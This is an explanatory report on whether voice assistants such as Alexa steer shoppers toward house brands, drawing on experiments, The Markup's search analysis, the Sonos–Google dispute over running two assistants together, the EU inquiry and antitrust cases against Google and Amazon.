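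Steering is profitable only if few customers notice it and leave, and the experiment suggests that it may not put many of them off. Among people who accepted the first offer, those who bought Amazon Basics were as satisfied as those who bought Duracell, and as willing to let the assistant choose for them in future. People were less willing to delegate when the price seemed wrong for the brand, such as when Amazon Basics was expensive or Duracell was cheap. A provider that used its position to raise the price of its house brand might therefore lose some trust, though it could keep recommending the brand at a low price.

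People who listened to more offers were less satisfied, by about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale for each additional offer. This doesn't show that hearing fewer options makes people happier, because participants chose when to stop, and someone who dislikes the first three offers will both keep listening and end up less satisfied. Most participants had seldom or never used a home voice assistant, and they were spending the experimenters' money on something inexpensive, so the results may not apply to someone reordering printer ink with their own money.

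Speech can also make people less attentive to price. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) compared spoken offers with identical offers on a screen. In one experiment, students received a small sum of money and could buy a coffee for $1.50 or a coffee with a doughnut for $2.75, keeping the change. (Those in Hong Kong got equivalent offers in local currency.) Of those who used a voice assistant, 74% chose the more expensive option, compared with 60% of those who read the offer on a web page. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, but the pattern recurred with delivery charges, stadium seats and boxes of chocolates.

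The chocolates show why. The standard box cost $20.99 and the luxury box $34.99, and the offer described the luxury flavours at some length. About 52% of listeners chose the luxury box, compared with 35% of readers. Afterwards, both groups recognised the flavours equally well, but the listeners got far fewer of the prices right. As in Munz's experiments, listeners were worse at retaining facts that are meaningful only by comparison, such as prices, but they could find a detail like gold flakes appealing without comparing anything.

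Park and colleagues also tested a chatbot that used the same script in writing. When participants chose how quickly to receive an iPad, 52% of those using the voice assistant paid for faster delivery, compared with 24% of those using the chatbot and 23% of those on an ordinary web page. Conversing in writing made no difference, so the effect seems to come from listening. In all these experiments the software stated both prices correctly. A provider that earned more on faster delivery would benefit from speech even if its assistant told customers everything they needed to know.

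### Do people spend more after they get a smart speaker?

A provider may care more about how much a household buys in total than about which batteries it buys. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2021) studied total spending in *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce*, using 31 weeks of purchase records from Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer that sells a smart speaker called Tmall Genie. They matched people who began using a Genie with similar customers who did not, and compared how spending changed in each group. In the first four months, the new users' weekly spending on the platform rose by 16.6% on average.

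The increase was larger for products that people buy often and know well, and for those with few close substitutes, such as books. Spoken orders work best when shoppers have little to compare. The increase weakened over time, although repeat purchases through the speaker stayed higher. New users also spent more when shopping on a computer, mainly because they bought more things rather than more expensive ones.

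This is a much better result for a provider than Amazon reportedly had, with few Echo owners buying anything by voice. It gives some support to the idea behind Amazon's "downstream impact" measure, that a speaker can pay for itself through purchases made elsewhere. But someone who buys a speaker from a retailer may already be planning to shop there more, and matching customers on their past behaviour cannot fully rule that out. Alibaba also had an interest in the answer, and NYU Stern's *Alexa and Other Voice-Activated Shopping Devices Boost Consumer Spending* lists two Alibaba employees as co-authors of an earlier draft.

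Higher spending doesn't show that the Genie steered anybody either. A household that can order soap while washing up may buy more of it because ordering has become easier, and be glad of it. Park and colleagues found a different pattern in the records of a video rental service. In the six months after households began using a voice assistant to rent films, they rented about 3% fewer films but paid 22% more per film. Both providers earned more, Alibaba because people bought more and the video service because they chose more expensive films. The video service's pattern looks more like the inattention to price in the experiments.

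### House brands on Amazon's website

The best evidence on how Amazon treats its own products comes from its website. *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results*, published by the news organisation The Markup in 2021, examined which products Amazon puts first. The Markup's software ran 11,342 popular searches in a single day in January of that year, without logging in. The Markup kept the 3,492 searches that returned at least one product from what Amazon calls "our brands", which covers both Amazon's own brands and brands that other companies own but sell only on Amazon.

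Amazon's own and exclusive brands made up 5.8% of the listings and held the top position in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the listings but held the top position about as often, in 20.8% of searches. Advertisers had bought the remaining listings and top positions. Excluding paid positions, Amazon's own and exclusive brands made up 7% of the listings and held 48% of the top positions.

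The choice of searches makes these figures higher than they would be for Amazon as a whole. Amazon's brands came first in only about 6% of all 11,342 searches, because most searches returned none of them. But when a search did return Amazon's brands, they were very likely to come first.

The Markup tested whether Amazon's products owed their placement to merit. It used a random forest, a statistical model that combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict which of the top two unsponsored products on a page came first. The model was right 73% of the time when it used seven pieces of information, including star ratings, numbers of reviews, who shipped the product and whether the product was one of Amazon's brands. It was right 71% of the time when it used only the Amazon branding, and 64% of the time when it used everything else.

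Brand ownership was thus the best predictor that The Markup tested, but it left out price, because pack sizes varied, and had no data on sales or returns. Its only data on clicks was whether a product had been among the three most clicked in popular searches. If shoppers buy Amazon's paper towels in large numbers and rarely return them, a ranking based on sales and returns would put them near the top, and their rank would appear in the model as an effect of Amazon's ownership.

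Most of the top positions can be explained without a model, however, because about 84% of the Amazon products in first place carried the label "featured from our brands". Amazon told The Markup that it does not favour its store brands in search and that these listings are "merchandising placements", not search results. But they appeared in the grid of search results, and they were marked as sponsored in the page's code, where shoppers did not see it. Reserving a position for Amazon's own and exclusive brands is self-preferencing in the ordinary sense. It is not necessarily illegal, and supermarkets also put their own brands at eye level.

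Shoppers might discount the placement if they recognised it. In a survey that The Markup commissioned, only 17% of American adults expected the first unsponsored result to be one of Amazon's own brands. Nine in ten did not know that Amazon owned Solimo, one of its best-selling brands. Of the Amazon brands and exclusives in the search results, 37% had neither a label nor a familiar Amazon name.

In Dash and colleagues' experiment, the product Alexa called "a top result" was rarely the first result on Amazon's website. Bain reported that Alexa fell back on the first unsponsored result when there was no Amazon's Choice product. In those cases, Alexa would have shared the website's bias if that result was a "featured" Amazon brand. Dash and colleagues' experiment took place in India and The Markup's in the United States, so they do not contradict each other. Still, they mean that nobody can infer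 how often Alexa recommended house brands from how often the website did.

### Were shoppers worse off?

Farronato and colleagues tested how Amazon's own brands affect shoppers by hiding those brands from search results. They recruited Americans who often bought from Amazon on a computer and had them install a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed Amazon's brands and closed up the gaps. For another, it removed the same number of products at random, and a control group saw the ordinary page. The main task, which 1,579 people completed, was to put six household products on a wish list. To make participants choose seriously, the researchers bought one of the listed products for every third participant.

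People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings to those chosen by the control group, and did not search for longer. Over the following eight weeks, they did not visit other shops more often. The one marked difference was that the products they chose had about 19,000 reviews on average, compared with about 28,000 in the control group. Fewer reviews may mean a product is less popular, but the gap may also reflect the years in which Amazon gave its own brands better positions.

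Similar averages can hide losses for some shoppers. In a survey at the end of the experiment, participants said they would pay on average $23.25 for an Amazon version of a $25 product, but many would have paid the full $25 and some would have paid more. Farronato and colleagues therefore used participants' choices to estimate how much price, ratings, position on the page and Amazon's brands mattered to different shoppers. They used these estimates to calculate consumer surplus, which is how much more a purchase is worth to the buyer than its price.

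They estimate that a search in the affected categories gave shoppers an average surplus of $3.23, and that removing Amazon's brands would lower it by 5.4%, or 17 cents. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices, and the rest from people losing products they liked. Some of the loss would come simply from having fewer products to choose from, since removing an equal number of random products lowered the surplus by 3%. The largest loss was in batteries, which many of the experiments with voice assistants used. A shopper whom Alexa steers to Amazon Basics batteries may well be getting a product that many people would have chosen.

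Removing house brands altogether is a drastic remedy, so the researchers also considered moving them down the page. Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than products with similar visible features, such as price, ratings and delivery. The lead was still about five places after the researchers also accounted for qualities that shoppers evidently valued but the data did not record, as when people keep choosing a product with unremarkable ratings. This answers part of the objection to The Markup's analysis, because popularity explained only some of the lead.

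Removing the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands did not help shoppers in a model by Farronato and colleagues. Moving the brands down six places reduced consumer surplus by 0.3%, or about one cent per search, and moving them down five places had almost the same effect. Some people like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly, and their losses slightly outweighed everyone else's gains. This suggests that the ranking advantage on the website made little difference to shoppers on average, at least in the short run, though the effect is too small to show that self-preferencing is good for them.

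The estimates depend on several assumptions. The experiment did not vary prices, so the researchers set shoppers' average sensitivity to price using outside figures on sellers' profit margins. Their model lets sellers change prices but not improve products, introduce new ones or leave the market. If rival battery makers gave up because they could never reach the top of the page, the estimates would not include the resulting harm. They also exclude rivals' lost profits, because consumer surplus counts only buyers. Andrey Fradkin, one of the paper's authors, took a job at Amazon in August 2025. According to the paper, the research was complete by then and his co-authors did not discuss later changes with him.

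A more basic reason not to apply the one-cent estimate to a smart speaker is that shoppers in the model typically had more than fifty products in front of them. Those who disliked Amazon's brands could skip the first few listings, and those who liked them could still find them six places further down. Shoppers can do neither when a speaker names only one product. Moving Amazon's product a single place, from second to first or from first to second, then changes the only product they hear about.

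The differences in taste that made a neutral ranking slightly harmful on the website would therefore matter more in speech, but they are not a reason to always name Amazon's own brand. A single recommendation suits people only if the assistant can tell what kind of customer is asking. Amazon can often tell from the household's past purchases. Bain found that Alexa first offered people what they had bought before, so a loyal Duracell customer would be offered Duracell rather than Amazon Basics. But a customer whom Alexa had once steered to Amazon Basics would be offered it again, and would not hear about Duracell unless they turned down that first suggestion.

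## How did defaults and exclusive terms tie users to one voice assistant?

Most smart speakers had only one assistant, so a shopper who disliked the batteries Alexa suggested usually could not ask a different one on the same device. Two defaults determined which company's products a household heard about: the assistant that answered on the device, and the music, search or shopping service it used when the user didn't name one.

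Companies that make both speakers and assistants put their own assistant in their speakers. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022), the detailed record of its inquiry into connected consumer devices, a few also built another company's assistant into some devices, but always kept their own as the default. An Echo owner who came to prefer Google Assistant had to buy another speaker. Independent manufacturers could offer a choice of assistants, but only a few did.

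A user's choice of assistant largely determined which services they used. Amazon, Apple and Google generally made their own music services the default on their speakers. The leading providers also sent requests for podcasts, books, video and shopping to their own services wherever they had one. Otherwise, they might pick an outside company. One such company told the European Commission that it had won a competitive selection, while another said the provider had approached it for reasons it did not know.

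The assistant's provider typically set these defaults even on other companies' speakers. Someone who picked Alexa on one of those speakers therefore also got Amazon's choice of music service until they changed the default.

### Changing a default

Sonos, an American speaker manufacturer, offered both Alexa and Google Assistant, but each speaker could run only one of them at a time. Its chief executive, Spence (2020), in *Written Testimony of Patrick Spence*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that customers had to open an app and pick one by hand. Together with the set-up procedures that manufacturers described to the European Commission, this means that switching took roughly four steps:

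1. Open the app and choose the other assistant for that speaker, in place of the first.
2. Sign in to an account with the new assistant's provider, or create one, and complete that provider's set-up process.
3. Link music services and household devices to the new assistant.
4. Repeat the choice for every other speaker that should change.

Changing the music service took less work. Users added their preferred service in the assistant's phone app, signed in to link their account and set the service as the default. Anyone who did not want to do this could name the service in every request, as in "play jazz on Spotify".

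It often makes sense for users to name the service in each request instead of changing the default. If changing the default takes ten minutes and saying "on Spotify" takes one second, it takes 600 requests to make up the time, or more than six months at three requests a day. But the default service still gets every request in which the user forgets to name another or doesn't care enough to do so. One content company told the European Commission that people using voice commands "seldom include brands in their commands", so generic requests went to the preferred app and the company's own service was very hard to find.

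Shopping was harder to switch to another provider than music was. Amazon presented shopping and e-books as built-in features of Alexa, not as services for the user to add. Zittrain (2021), a Harvard professor of law and computer science, observed in *The Internet of Things Moment*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, that Alexa handled purchases most smoothly at Amazon's own shop. Google Assistant likewise answered questions with Google's search engine. Users who wanted to shop elsewhere or use another search engine by voice mostly needed a different assistant.

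### The dispute between Sonos and Google

Sonos had a way to spare users the choice between assistants. In its report on the dispute, What Hi-Fi? wrote that the company had been working since 2017 on letting Alexa and Google Assistant run side by side. When Sonos added Google Assistant in 2019, customers could already use both in one home, for instance with Google Assistant on the living-room speaker and Alexa in the kitchen. Sonos engineers explained that a user could also ask an Alexa speaker in the bedroom to play a song on a Google speaker in another room. In its launch announcement, Sonos said it wanted to put several assistants on the same device as soon as possible.

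Running two assistants at the same time would have let users choose between them with each request, instead of once in an app. A user could have said "Alexa" to order batteries and "Hey Google" to ask how long they last. In January 2020 Spence told the House subcommittee that Sonos had developed the technology and customers wanted it, but Google would not permit it. As a condition of supplying Google Assistant, Google had demanded that Sonos never run it at the same time as another general voice assistant.

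Sonos had good reason to accept. It regarded both assistants as essential to selling smart speakers, and Spence put Amazon and Google's combined share of the American smart speaker market at roughly 85%. Sonos also depended on Google for advertising and on Amazon for cloud computing and online sales. In its written answers to the subcommittee, *Responses for the Record* (2020), Sonos said that bargaining over those services left its speaker business open to retaliation. It also accused Google of demanding to see new products more than a year before release, even though certifying them for Google Assistant needed only a few months' notice.

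Sonos, which made these complaints, competed with Google's and Amazon's much cheaper speakers and had just sued Google for patent infringement. But Google did not deny the contract term at issue. According to What Hi-Fi?, citing a *Washington Post* report, Google's distribution agreement required its assistant to operate as "the only general-purpose AI" on the device. Google replied only that it was committed to an open and interoperable smart home.

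Google defended itself mostly by pointing to other devices. In *Written Testimony of Wilson White* (2021), Google told the Senate subcommittee that owners of many Android devices could install Alexa and make it the default, and that several of its Fitbit devices supported both assistants. The testimony does not address the term in Sonos's contract. Replacing Google Assistant with Alexa on a phone is also different from having both available on a speaker, because the phone's user still has to choose one in advance.

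When questioned at the June 2021 hearing, White said that Google had to balance interoperability against privacy, security and the user's experience, and that having two assistants listen at once posed technical challenges. Eddie Lazarus, Sonos's chief legal officer, replied that Sonos already had technology that worked. 9to5Google reported that White said he would love to see a demonstration.

The restriction may not have served Google's interests. White cited an estimate that nearly 70% of Americans who used a smart speaker in 2021 would use an Echo. Many Sonos customers must have already preferred Alexa, and Google's terms prevented those who chose it for a speaker from also using Google Assistant there. Letting both assistants run on the same speaker would have given Google some of those customers' requests. It would also have let Amazon take shopping requests from people who had chosen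 Google Assistant, and Google may have cared more about keeping those users to itself. Its motive is uncertain, and it may also have wanted to avoid a clumsy product.

Apple could put similar pressure on manufacturers through Siri. It decides which devices work with Siri, and manufacturers usually want theirs to be included because so many people carry an iPhone. Zittrain warned that this lets an operating system's owner make demands that affect which deals a manufacturer can strike with the owner's rivals.

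### Amazon's alliance

Amazon eventually took the opposite public position from Google. According to Sonos, both companies at first felt threatened by concurrency and tried to suppress it, but by March 2020 only Google still opposed it. By then Amazon had founded the Voice Interoperability Initiative, whose members promised to support several assistants on one device, each with its own wake word. The announcement from Amazon (2019) listed Microsoft, Spotify, Salesforce, Verizon and Sonos among the members, along with chip makers such as Intel and Qualcomm.

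Google, Apple and Samsung had not joined, according to the headline of The Verge's *Amazon creates a huge alliance to demand voice assistant compatibility*, and their absence mattered more than the names on the list. Without them, the alliance could mostly pair Alexa with assistants that few people would choose over it, such as those of the telephone company Orange or the business software company Salesforce. Amazon gave up little by sharing a speaker with these assistants, and Alexa gained a place on more devices.

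Lazarus made this objection at the Senate hearing, calling the initiative an excellent idea but "just an onramp into the Amazon ecosystem" because users could not mix the big companies' assistants, according to TechTarget's *Senators push Amazon, Google on connected IoT device market*. Ryan McCrate, a lawyer for Amazon, told the senators that customers should be able to choose among assistants by preference or task. The two statements are compatible because Amazon could sincerely want Google Assistant alongside Alexa on other companies' speakers and still benefit from an alliance that lacked it. Google's own contracts were part of the reason Google Assistant was missing.

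The alliance gained members faster than it produced devices. Fortune (2020) reported that it grew from about 30 companies to 77 in its first year. By June 2021, Amazon (2021) listed several devices that supported more than one assistant, including Facebook's Portal video-calling screen, a Garmin navigation device, a Deutsche Telekom speaker and some LG televisions. A year later, the industry publication Voicebot noted in *10 Minutes on Alexa's New Multi-Assistant Model with Voicebot's Bret Kinsella* (2022) that there had been no progress for two years on new devices running Alexa beside another assistant, and that Facebook was about to discontinue the Portal.

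### What companies told the European Commission

The European Commission opened its inquiry in July 2020, six months after Spence's testimony. It sent questionnaires to makers of household and wearable devices, providers of voice assistants and of services such as music and shopping, and organisations that set technical standards. The companies that answered also handed over more than 1,000 agreements, according to *Antitrust* (2022), a summary the Commission published with its final report.

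The companies were not a representative sample, nor were they meant to be. Over 70% had worldwide turnover above €500 million, according to the European Commission's *Preliminary report* (2021), and the few small firms were mainly start-ups and specialised service providers. The inquiry may therefore have missed complaints from small manufacturers with even less bargaining power than Sonos.

The manufacturers disagreed about exclusivity. Some were content to offer a single assistant. Others wanted to offer two, said that customers wanted this too, and complained that only a handful of companies had been able to negotiate it. Some had resorted to making a separate product line for each assistant. The European Commission concluded that attempts to secure exclusivity could raise competition concerns if they kept rival assistants off a device. In a footnote on concurrency, it cited Spence's testimony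 and the US Department of Justice's October 2020 complaint against Google as evidence of similar concerns in the United States.

Manufacturers also complained of tying, which means making one product available only together with another. The European Commission noted in its final report that some said they could license an assistant only if they also took other software or applications from its provider.

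Many other complaints were about who deals with the customer. Someone who tells Alexa to start the dishwasher may never mention the dishwasher's brand, and may come to think of Alexa as what runs the kitchen. Leading providers also required people to set up other companies' devices through the provider's app, and commonly through a provider account, so the manufacturer could lose the chance to collect contact details or ask permission to send offers. A few music, video and radio companies feared that providers would put advertising around their programmes without their consent.

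Control of the set-up process also gave the provider more data. It could see how people used other companies' services through its assistant, while those companies complained that they received little of this information, or received it late. A default music service collects data on a listener's tastes with every request, and a rival that the same listener uses once a month can't recommend songs as well. An early lead gained from being the default might therefore become an advantage in quality, which would give the user a good reason not to switch.

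In a sector inquiry, the European Commission records concerns but does not find any company in breach of the law. It may then investigate particular companies under the EU's rules against anti-competitive agreements and abuse of a dominant position, but each case needs its own assessment. In this inquiry, the Commission found that most devices came with one assistant and that leading providers directed requests to their own services, but it reported only as an allegation that defaults kept people with a service for longer.

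### Is a single default better for users?

A speaker with one assistant is easier to use because people have only one name to remember and don't have to work out which assistant is keeping a timer. A second assistant also adds a second company whose software may mistake a stray word for its name and start recording. Some companies told the European Commission that defaults were standard and legitimate and that users could override them. Pre-installation can even help a little-known service reach people who would never have looked for it.

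Some observers saw no competition problem either. Westling, of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, wrote to the Senate subcommittee that when a company's devices work well together, its rivals may struggle without any harm to consumers or competition. This defence is hard for Google to use because Sonos wanted permission to sell a product that customers could use in more ways, not protection from a better one.

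Simplicity and privacy are good reasons to sell a speaker with one assistant switched on, but much weaker reasons for a contract that prevents the owner from switching on another. People who worry about two companies listening can leave the second assistant off. Google might reasonably have insisted that its assistant work properly when sharing a speaker, but it already tested products before approving them and could have tested for this too.

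Both Sonos and the Commission's respondents were more confident that defaults stick than the evidence warranted. People may keep a default because changing it is tiresome, or because they like it. Distinguishing these reasons would require comparing similar households whose speakers came with different defaults, and neither Sonos nor the inquiry offered such a comparison. Some companies in the inquiry were not very concerned about defaults, often because voice assistants still mattered little to their business.

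Payments are better evidence that users tend to keep defaults. Service providers told the European Commission that getting an application pre-installed on a device could cost a flat fee or a share of revenue, and some said contract clauses on prominent placement were among the hardest to agree on. Companies would have little reason to pay for a position that users routinely overrode. This shows that defaults bring in business, but not that they harm users. A listener who is equally happy with two music services loses nothing when one of them pays to be the default. Harm is more likely when a user prefers another service, but not enough to spend ten minutes in the settings.

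Switching assistants altogether takes more than ten minutes. Zittrain described how a teenager whose parents choose an iPhone might gradually acquire devices that work with Siri, and years later have to ask whether a new flat is "a Siri residence versus an Alexa one". Most device makers and service providers in the Commission's inquiry said users could download their data and move it elsewhere, but this was harder with voice assistants, partly because one assistant cannot easily import another's voice commands.

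### What changed afterwards

White told the senators there were "robust conversations" about interoperability, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top U.S. senator fears Big Tech at home as Alexa, Nest dominate*, a Reuters report. The clearest result came in August 2023, when Harman released JBL speakers with Alexa and Google Assistant both available at all times. Customers could register both and say either wake word (Amazon, 2023). The two companies used software from Amazon's initiative to stop the assistants from talking over each other.

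The JBL speakers partly support both sides of the argument at the Senate hearing. Putting two assistants on one speaker caused problems, as White had said, but they were ordinary engineering problems, as Lazarus had implied. Google also showed that it would accept concurrency with its largest rival, at least from one manufacturer.

Few others seem to have followed. In August 2026 the web page for Amazon's *Voice Interoperability Initiative* still led with the three-year-old JBL speakers as an industry first, though this is only a hint, since the page may be out of date. In 2022 Sonos launched its own voice control, which processes requests on the speaker and sends no recordings to the cloud. ABI Research's *Sonos Bets on Loosening Amazon and Google's Smart Home Voice Control Grip* reported that customers could use it alongside Alexa but not yet alongside Google Assistant.

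White had also cited Matter to the senators as evidence of openness. Matter is a shared technical standard that Amazon, Google and Apple all backed. It lets lamps, locks and thermostats from different manufacturers work with the big companies' systems, which makes it easier to leave one of those systems, but it does not give people a choice of assistant on a speaker that runs only one. Zittrain pointed out at the same hearing that such standards do not address dominance among the assistants themselves.

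The European Commission's inquiry had some effect before any law changed. In January 2022 the Commission noted that Amazon had revised some of its terms for manufacturers whose devices automatically reorder supplies, such as printers that order their own ink. The Commission also contributed its findings to the debate on the Digital Markets Act, then a draft EU law on the largest platforms.

None of this changed the default services. A JBL owner can choose between Google and Amazon with each request, but "Alexa, play some jazz" still goes to Alexa's default music service. Having both assistants on one speaker makes it easier to avoid an assistant whose defaults the owner dislikes, if the other assistant's defaults are better.

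## What have authorities established about self-preferencing?

As of December 2026, no court or competition authority appears to have ruled that a voice assistant unlawfully steered anyone's purchases. The existing rulings on self-preferencing concern search pages and online shops, but they matter for assistants because they show what an authority has to prove to establish that a company illegally favored its own products.

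Some of the best-known material about Amazon has little legal weight. A court judgment can establish that a company broke the law. Commitments bind a company, but an authority that accepts them usually doesn't decide whether the company did anything wrong. A lawsuit awaiting trial contains only allegations, and a congressional report has no legal force, even if its staff reviewed many documents. The table starts with the cases that have the most legal weight.

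| Case | Conduct | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (EU) | Promoting its own shopping service and demoting rivals in search results | Breach confirmed by the EU's highest court; €2.42 billion fine | Decision June 2017, final judgment September 2024 |
| Amazon logistics (Italy) | Favouring sellers who used Amazon's warehouses and delivery | Breach found by the competition authority; €1.13 billion fine, which Amazon appealed | December 2021 |
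| Amazon Buy Box, Prime and seller data (EU) | Favouring its own retail and logistics businesses; using rivals' data | Binding commitments, no finding of a breach | December 2022 |
| Amazon marketplace (UK) | Similar concerns | Binding commitments, no finding of a breach | November 2023 |
| Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon (US) | Mainly punishing sellers for lower prices elsewhere | Allegations; trial due 29 March 2027 | Filed September 2023 |
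| House antitrust report (US) | Self-preferencing by four companies, including through Alexa and Siri | Committee report without legal force | October 2020 |
| House referral of Amazon (US) | Allegedly misleading Congress | Request for a criminal investigation | March 2022 |

### What made Google's conduct unlawful

Google ran a comparison shopping service, which gathers offers from many online shops, alongside its general search engine. In 2017 the European Commission found that Google had given its own service's results the primary position on search pages in 13 European countries (SCL, *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service*, 2024). Rival services appeared among the ordinary results, where Google's algorithms could push them down the page. Google lost its first appeal in 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its second appeal on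 10 September 2024, ending the case (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-48/22 P*, 2024).

According to Mondaq's *The CJEU Confirms Google Shopping*, the judges held that self-preferencing is not, as "a general rule", a departure from fair competition. They found Google's conduct unlawful because it discriminated against rivals and fell outside "competition on the merits", which roughly means winning customers by offering something better or cheaper. The law firm Hammarskiöld stresses that the lower court had objected to the combination of Google promoting its own service and demoting competing ones where users expected neutral results.

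The rivals' dependence on Google also mattered. Comparison sites got a large share of their visitors from its search engine, where people mostly clicked on the first few results. The sites could not find enough visitors elsewhere to replace those they lost.

In a case like this, the European Commission must first show that the company dominates a market. It must then show that the conduct departs from competition on the merits and is at least capable of restricting competition. The company can defend itself by showing that the conduct was objectively necessary or brought users benefits that outweighed the harm.

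American law is structured similarly but has been more permissive of self-preferencing. The government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals rather than by having a better product. If the company offers a legitimate business reason, the government must show that the reason is a pretext or that the harm outweighs the benefit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, investigated Google's search results too. It closed that part of its inquiry in January 2013 without bringing a case because it concluded that Google could plausibly have changed its results to serve users better, even if some rivals suffered.

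Suppose an authority proved that Alexa recommended Amazon Basics for every battery order. It might show dominance if it could persuade a court that smart speakers were the relevant market. Showing that the recommendations restricted competition would be harder. Duracell also sells through supermarkets, other websites and Amazon's own search page, so losing a tiny number of spoken orders would hardly weaken it. The comparison sites had no such alternatives to Google. The case would be stronger if households placed a large share of their orders through assistants.

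### Harm to rivals and harm to users

Competition law mostly protects users by keeping rivals in the market. The European Commission won the Google Shopping case without having to prove that any particular shopper had paid too much or bought the wrong thing. Harm to a competitor does not by itself prove a violation, since a company can also take business from competitors by making a better product.

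In the earlier example, the house-brand batteries cost $8 and the rival's cost $10. An assistant that steers a customer to the house brand takes a sale from the rival but may save the customer $2. If it steered most of the country's battery buyers this way, the rival might cut back or leave the market, and the provider could then raise its price. A competition authority would worry about that later harm, which may be hard to predict while customers are still saving money.

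Users can also be harmed when no rival is shut out. An assistant might recommend whichever outside brand pays the provider the most, adding a dollar to every order. If all the brands can bid for the recommendation, they may compete as hard as before. An agent might also order snacks a household doesn't need, which harms the customer but doesn't necessarily take a sale from a competing snack company.

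Consumer protection law often suits such cases better because it prohibits misleading customers whether or not the company dominates a market. If Bain was right that Alexa read out sponsored listings in 2017 without saying they were sponsored, an authority could ask whether that misled shoppers, and it would not need to work out Amazon's share of the battery market.

The two kinds of harm also require different evidence. Farronato and colleagues estimated that removing the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands would cost shoppers about one cent per search. Amazon could cite that estimate against a claim that its rankings leave shoppers worse off in the short run. The estimate would be a weak answer to a claim that the rankings drive out rivals, because it does not cover that effect.

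### What Amazon promised in Europe

When several merchants sell the same product on Amazon, Amazon's software selects one of their offers for the Buy Box, the part of the page with the main purchase buttons. Most shoppers buy from the seller shown there. The Buy Box thus resembles Alexa's single spoken answer, except that the choice is between sellers of one product rather than between brands.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* (2024) counts the European Commission's proceedings against Amazon over the Buy Box, Prime and sellers' data as self-preferencing cases. The Commission suspected Amazon of favouring its own retail offers, and those of sellers who paid for its logistics, when choosing offers for the Buy Box and sellers for Prime. It also suspected Amazon's retail business of using confidential data about other sellers' orders and revenue to decide what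 to sell and at what price.

Amazon disputed several of these preliminary conclusions but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding on 20 December 2022. The main ones were:

- Amazon's retail business may not use non-public data from independent sellers to compete with them. This also applies to its house brands.
- Amazon must treat all sellers equally when it ranks offers for the Buy Box. It must also show a second offer if that offer differs enough from the first in price or delivery.
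- Amazon must apply non-discriminatory conditions to sellers who want to join Prime, and let them choose their own delivery company.

The commitments on Prime and the second offer last seven years, and the others last five. An independent trustee monitors compliance and reports to the Commission. If Amazon breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving that the original conduct was illegal.

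Most of these promises are easier to verify than a general promise to be fair. Anybody can see whether a page shows a second offer, although only someone with access to Amazon's systems can tell whether its retail staff have looked at sellers' data. The Commission anticipated that Amazon might show the second offer where nobody would notice it. After consulting other companies, it got Amazon to promise a more prominent display and a review in case shoppers still gave the offer too little attention.

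Even with equal treatment in the Buy Box, Amazon can still rank its own batteries above Duracell's in search results, because the two brands have separate product pages. The second offer also would not transfer easily to a speaker, which would have to read it aloud.

The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation into Amazon in July 2022 and accepted similar commitments in November 2023. Amazon promised not to use rival sellers' data to gain an unfair advantage, to treat offers equally when filling the Buy Box, and to let sellers negotiate their own delivery rates under Prime. As in the EU, a trustee monitors whether Amazon keeps its promises, and the authority did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

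In December 2021, Italy's competition authority announced its decision that Amazon had abused its dominant position by reserving important benefits, including the Prime label, for sellers who used its logistics service. The EU commitments on the Buy Box and Prime exclude Italy because that decision had already imposed remedies there. The Italian decision is the clearest official finding of self-preferencing by Amazon, but it concerns warehouses and delivery, not house brands or Alexa.

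### The American case awaiting trial

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon on 26 September 2023. RTTNews' *Federal Judge Sets October 2026 Date For FTC's Antitrust Trial Against Amazon* quotes the agency as saying that Amazon uses "interlocking anticompetitive and unfair strategies" to keep its monopoly. One allegation at the time was that Amazon biased its search results to favour its own products over others it knew were better.

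The main allegation, however, concerns prices in other shops. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), a news report on the latest filings, the FTC says Amazon contractually prohibited sellers from offering discounts elsewhere until 2019. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has excluded sellers' offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site.

A seller who charges $20 on Amazon might be able to charge $17 on a website with lower fees. But if the seller would lose the Buy Box over the lower price, it may be safer to charge $20 everywhere. Shoppers would then pay more even if they never used Amazon. The FTC and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. This practice differs from self-preferencing because the seller may lose the Buy Box to another independent seller.

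Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. A shopper who finds the same product for $3 less elsewhere may well feel cheated by the shop that recommended it. After an early ruling, the company said its practices "are good for competition, consumers, and the small- and medium-sized businesses" in its store, and that the FTC's approach would make shopping harder and more expensive (reported by The Verge and reposted in techyes.pages.dev's *Ftc amazon antitrust motion to dismiss*, 2024).

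In the autumn of 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's case against Amazon proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations would break the law if true. Chun found it plausible that they would, and left Amazon's business justifications for the trial. He will decide the case without a jury and will consider remedies separately if Amazon loses.

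The two sides have since fought over evidence. In February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon had used disappearing messages to hide the purpose of its pricing rules, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. Amazon called the accusation "reckless" and said it had hidden nothing. In July Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents that it had wrongly withheld as confidential legal advice, and to review others. The order doesn't show that the documents are incriminating.

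The trial was first due in October 2026 but is now due to begin on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. This date could slip too, as Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported a dispute over whether to keep it after a Californian judge called the January start of another Amazon trial unrealistic. In that case, California also alleges that Amazon's pricing policies raise prices in other shops. Amazon replied in August that retailers such as Walmart and Target make their own pricing decisions, according to MLex's *Amazon moves for judgment against California's competition claims* (2026). At the end of November, the FTC's trial date was unchanged, and the last replies to pretrial motions were due on 23 December.

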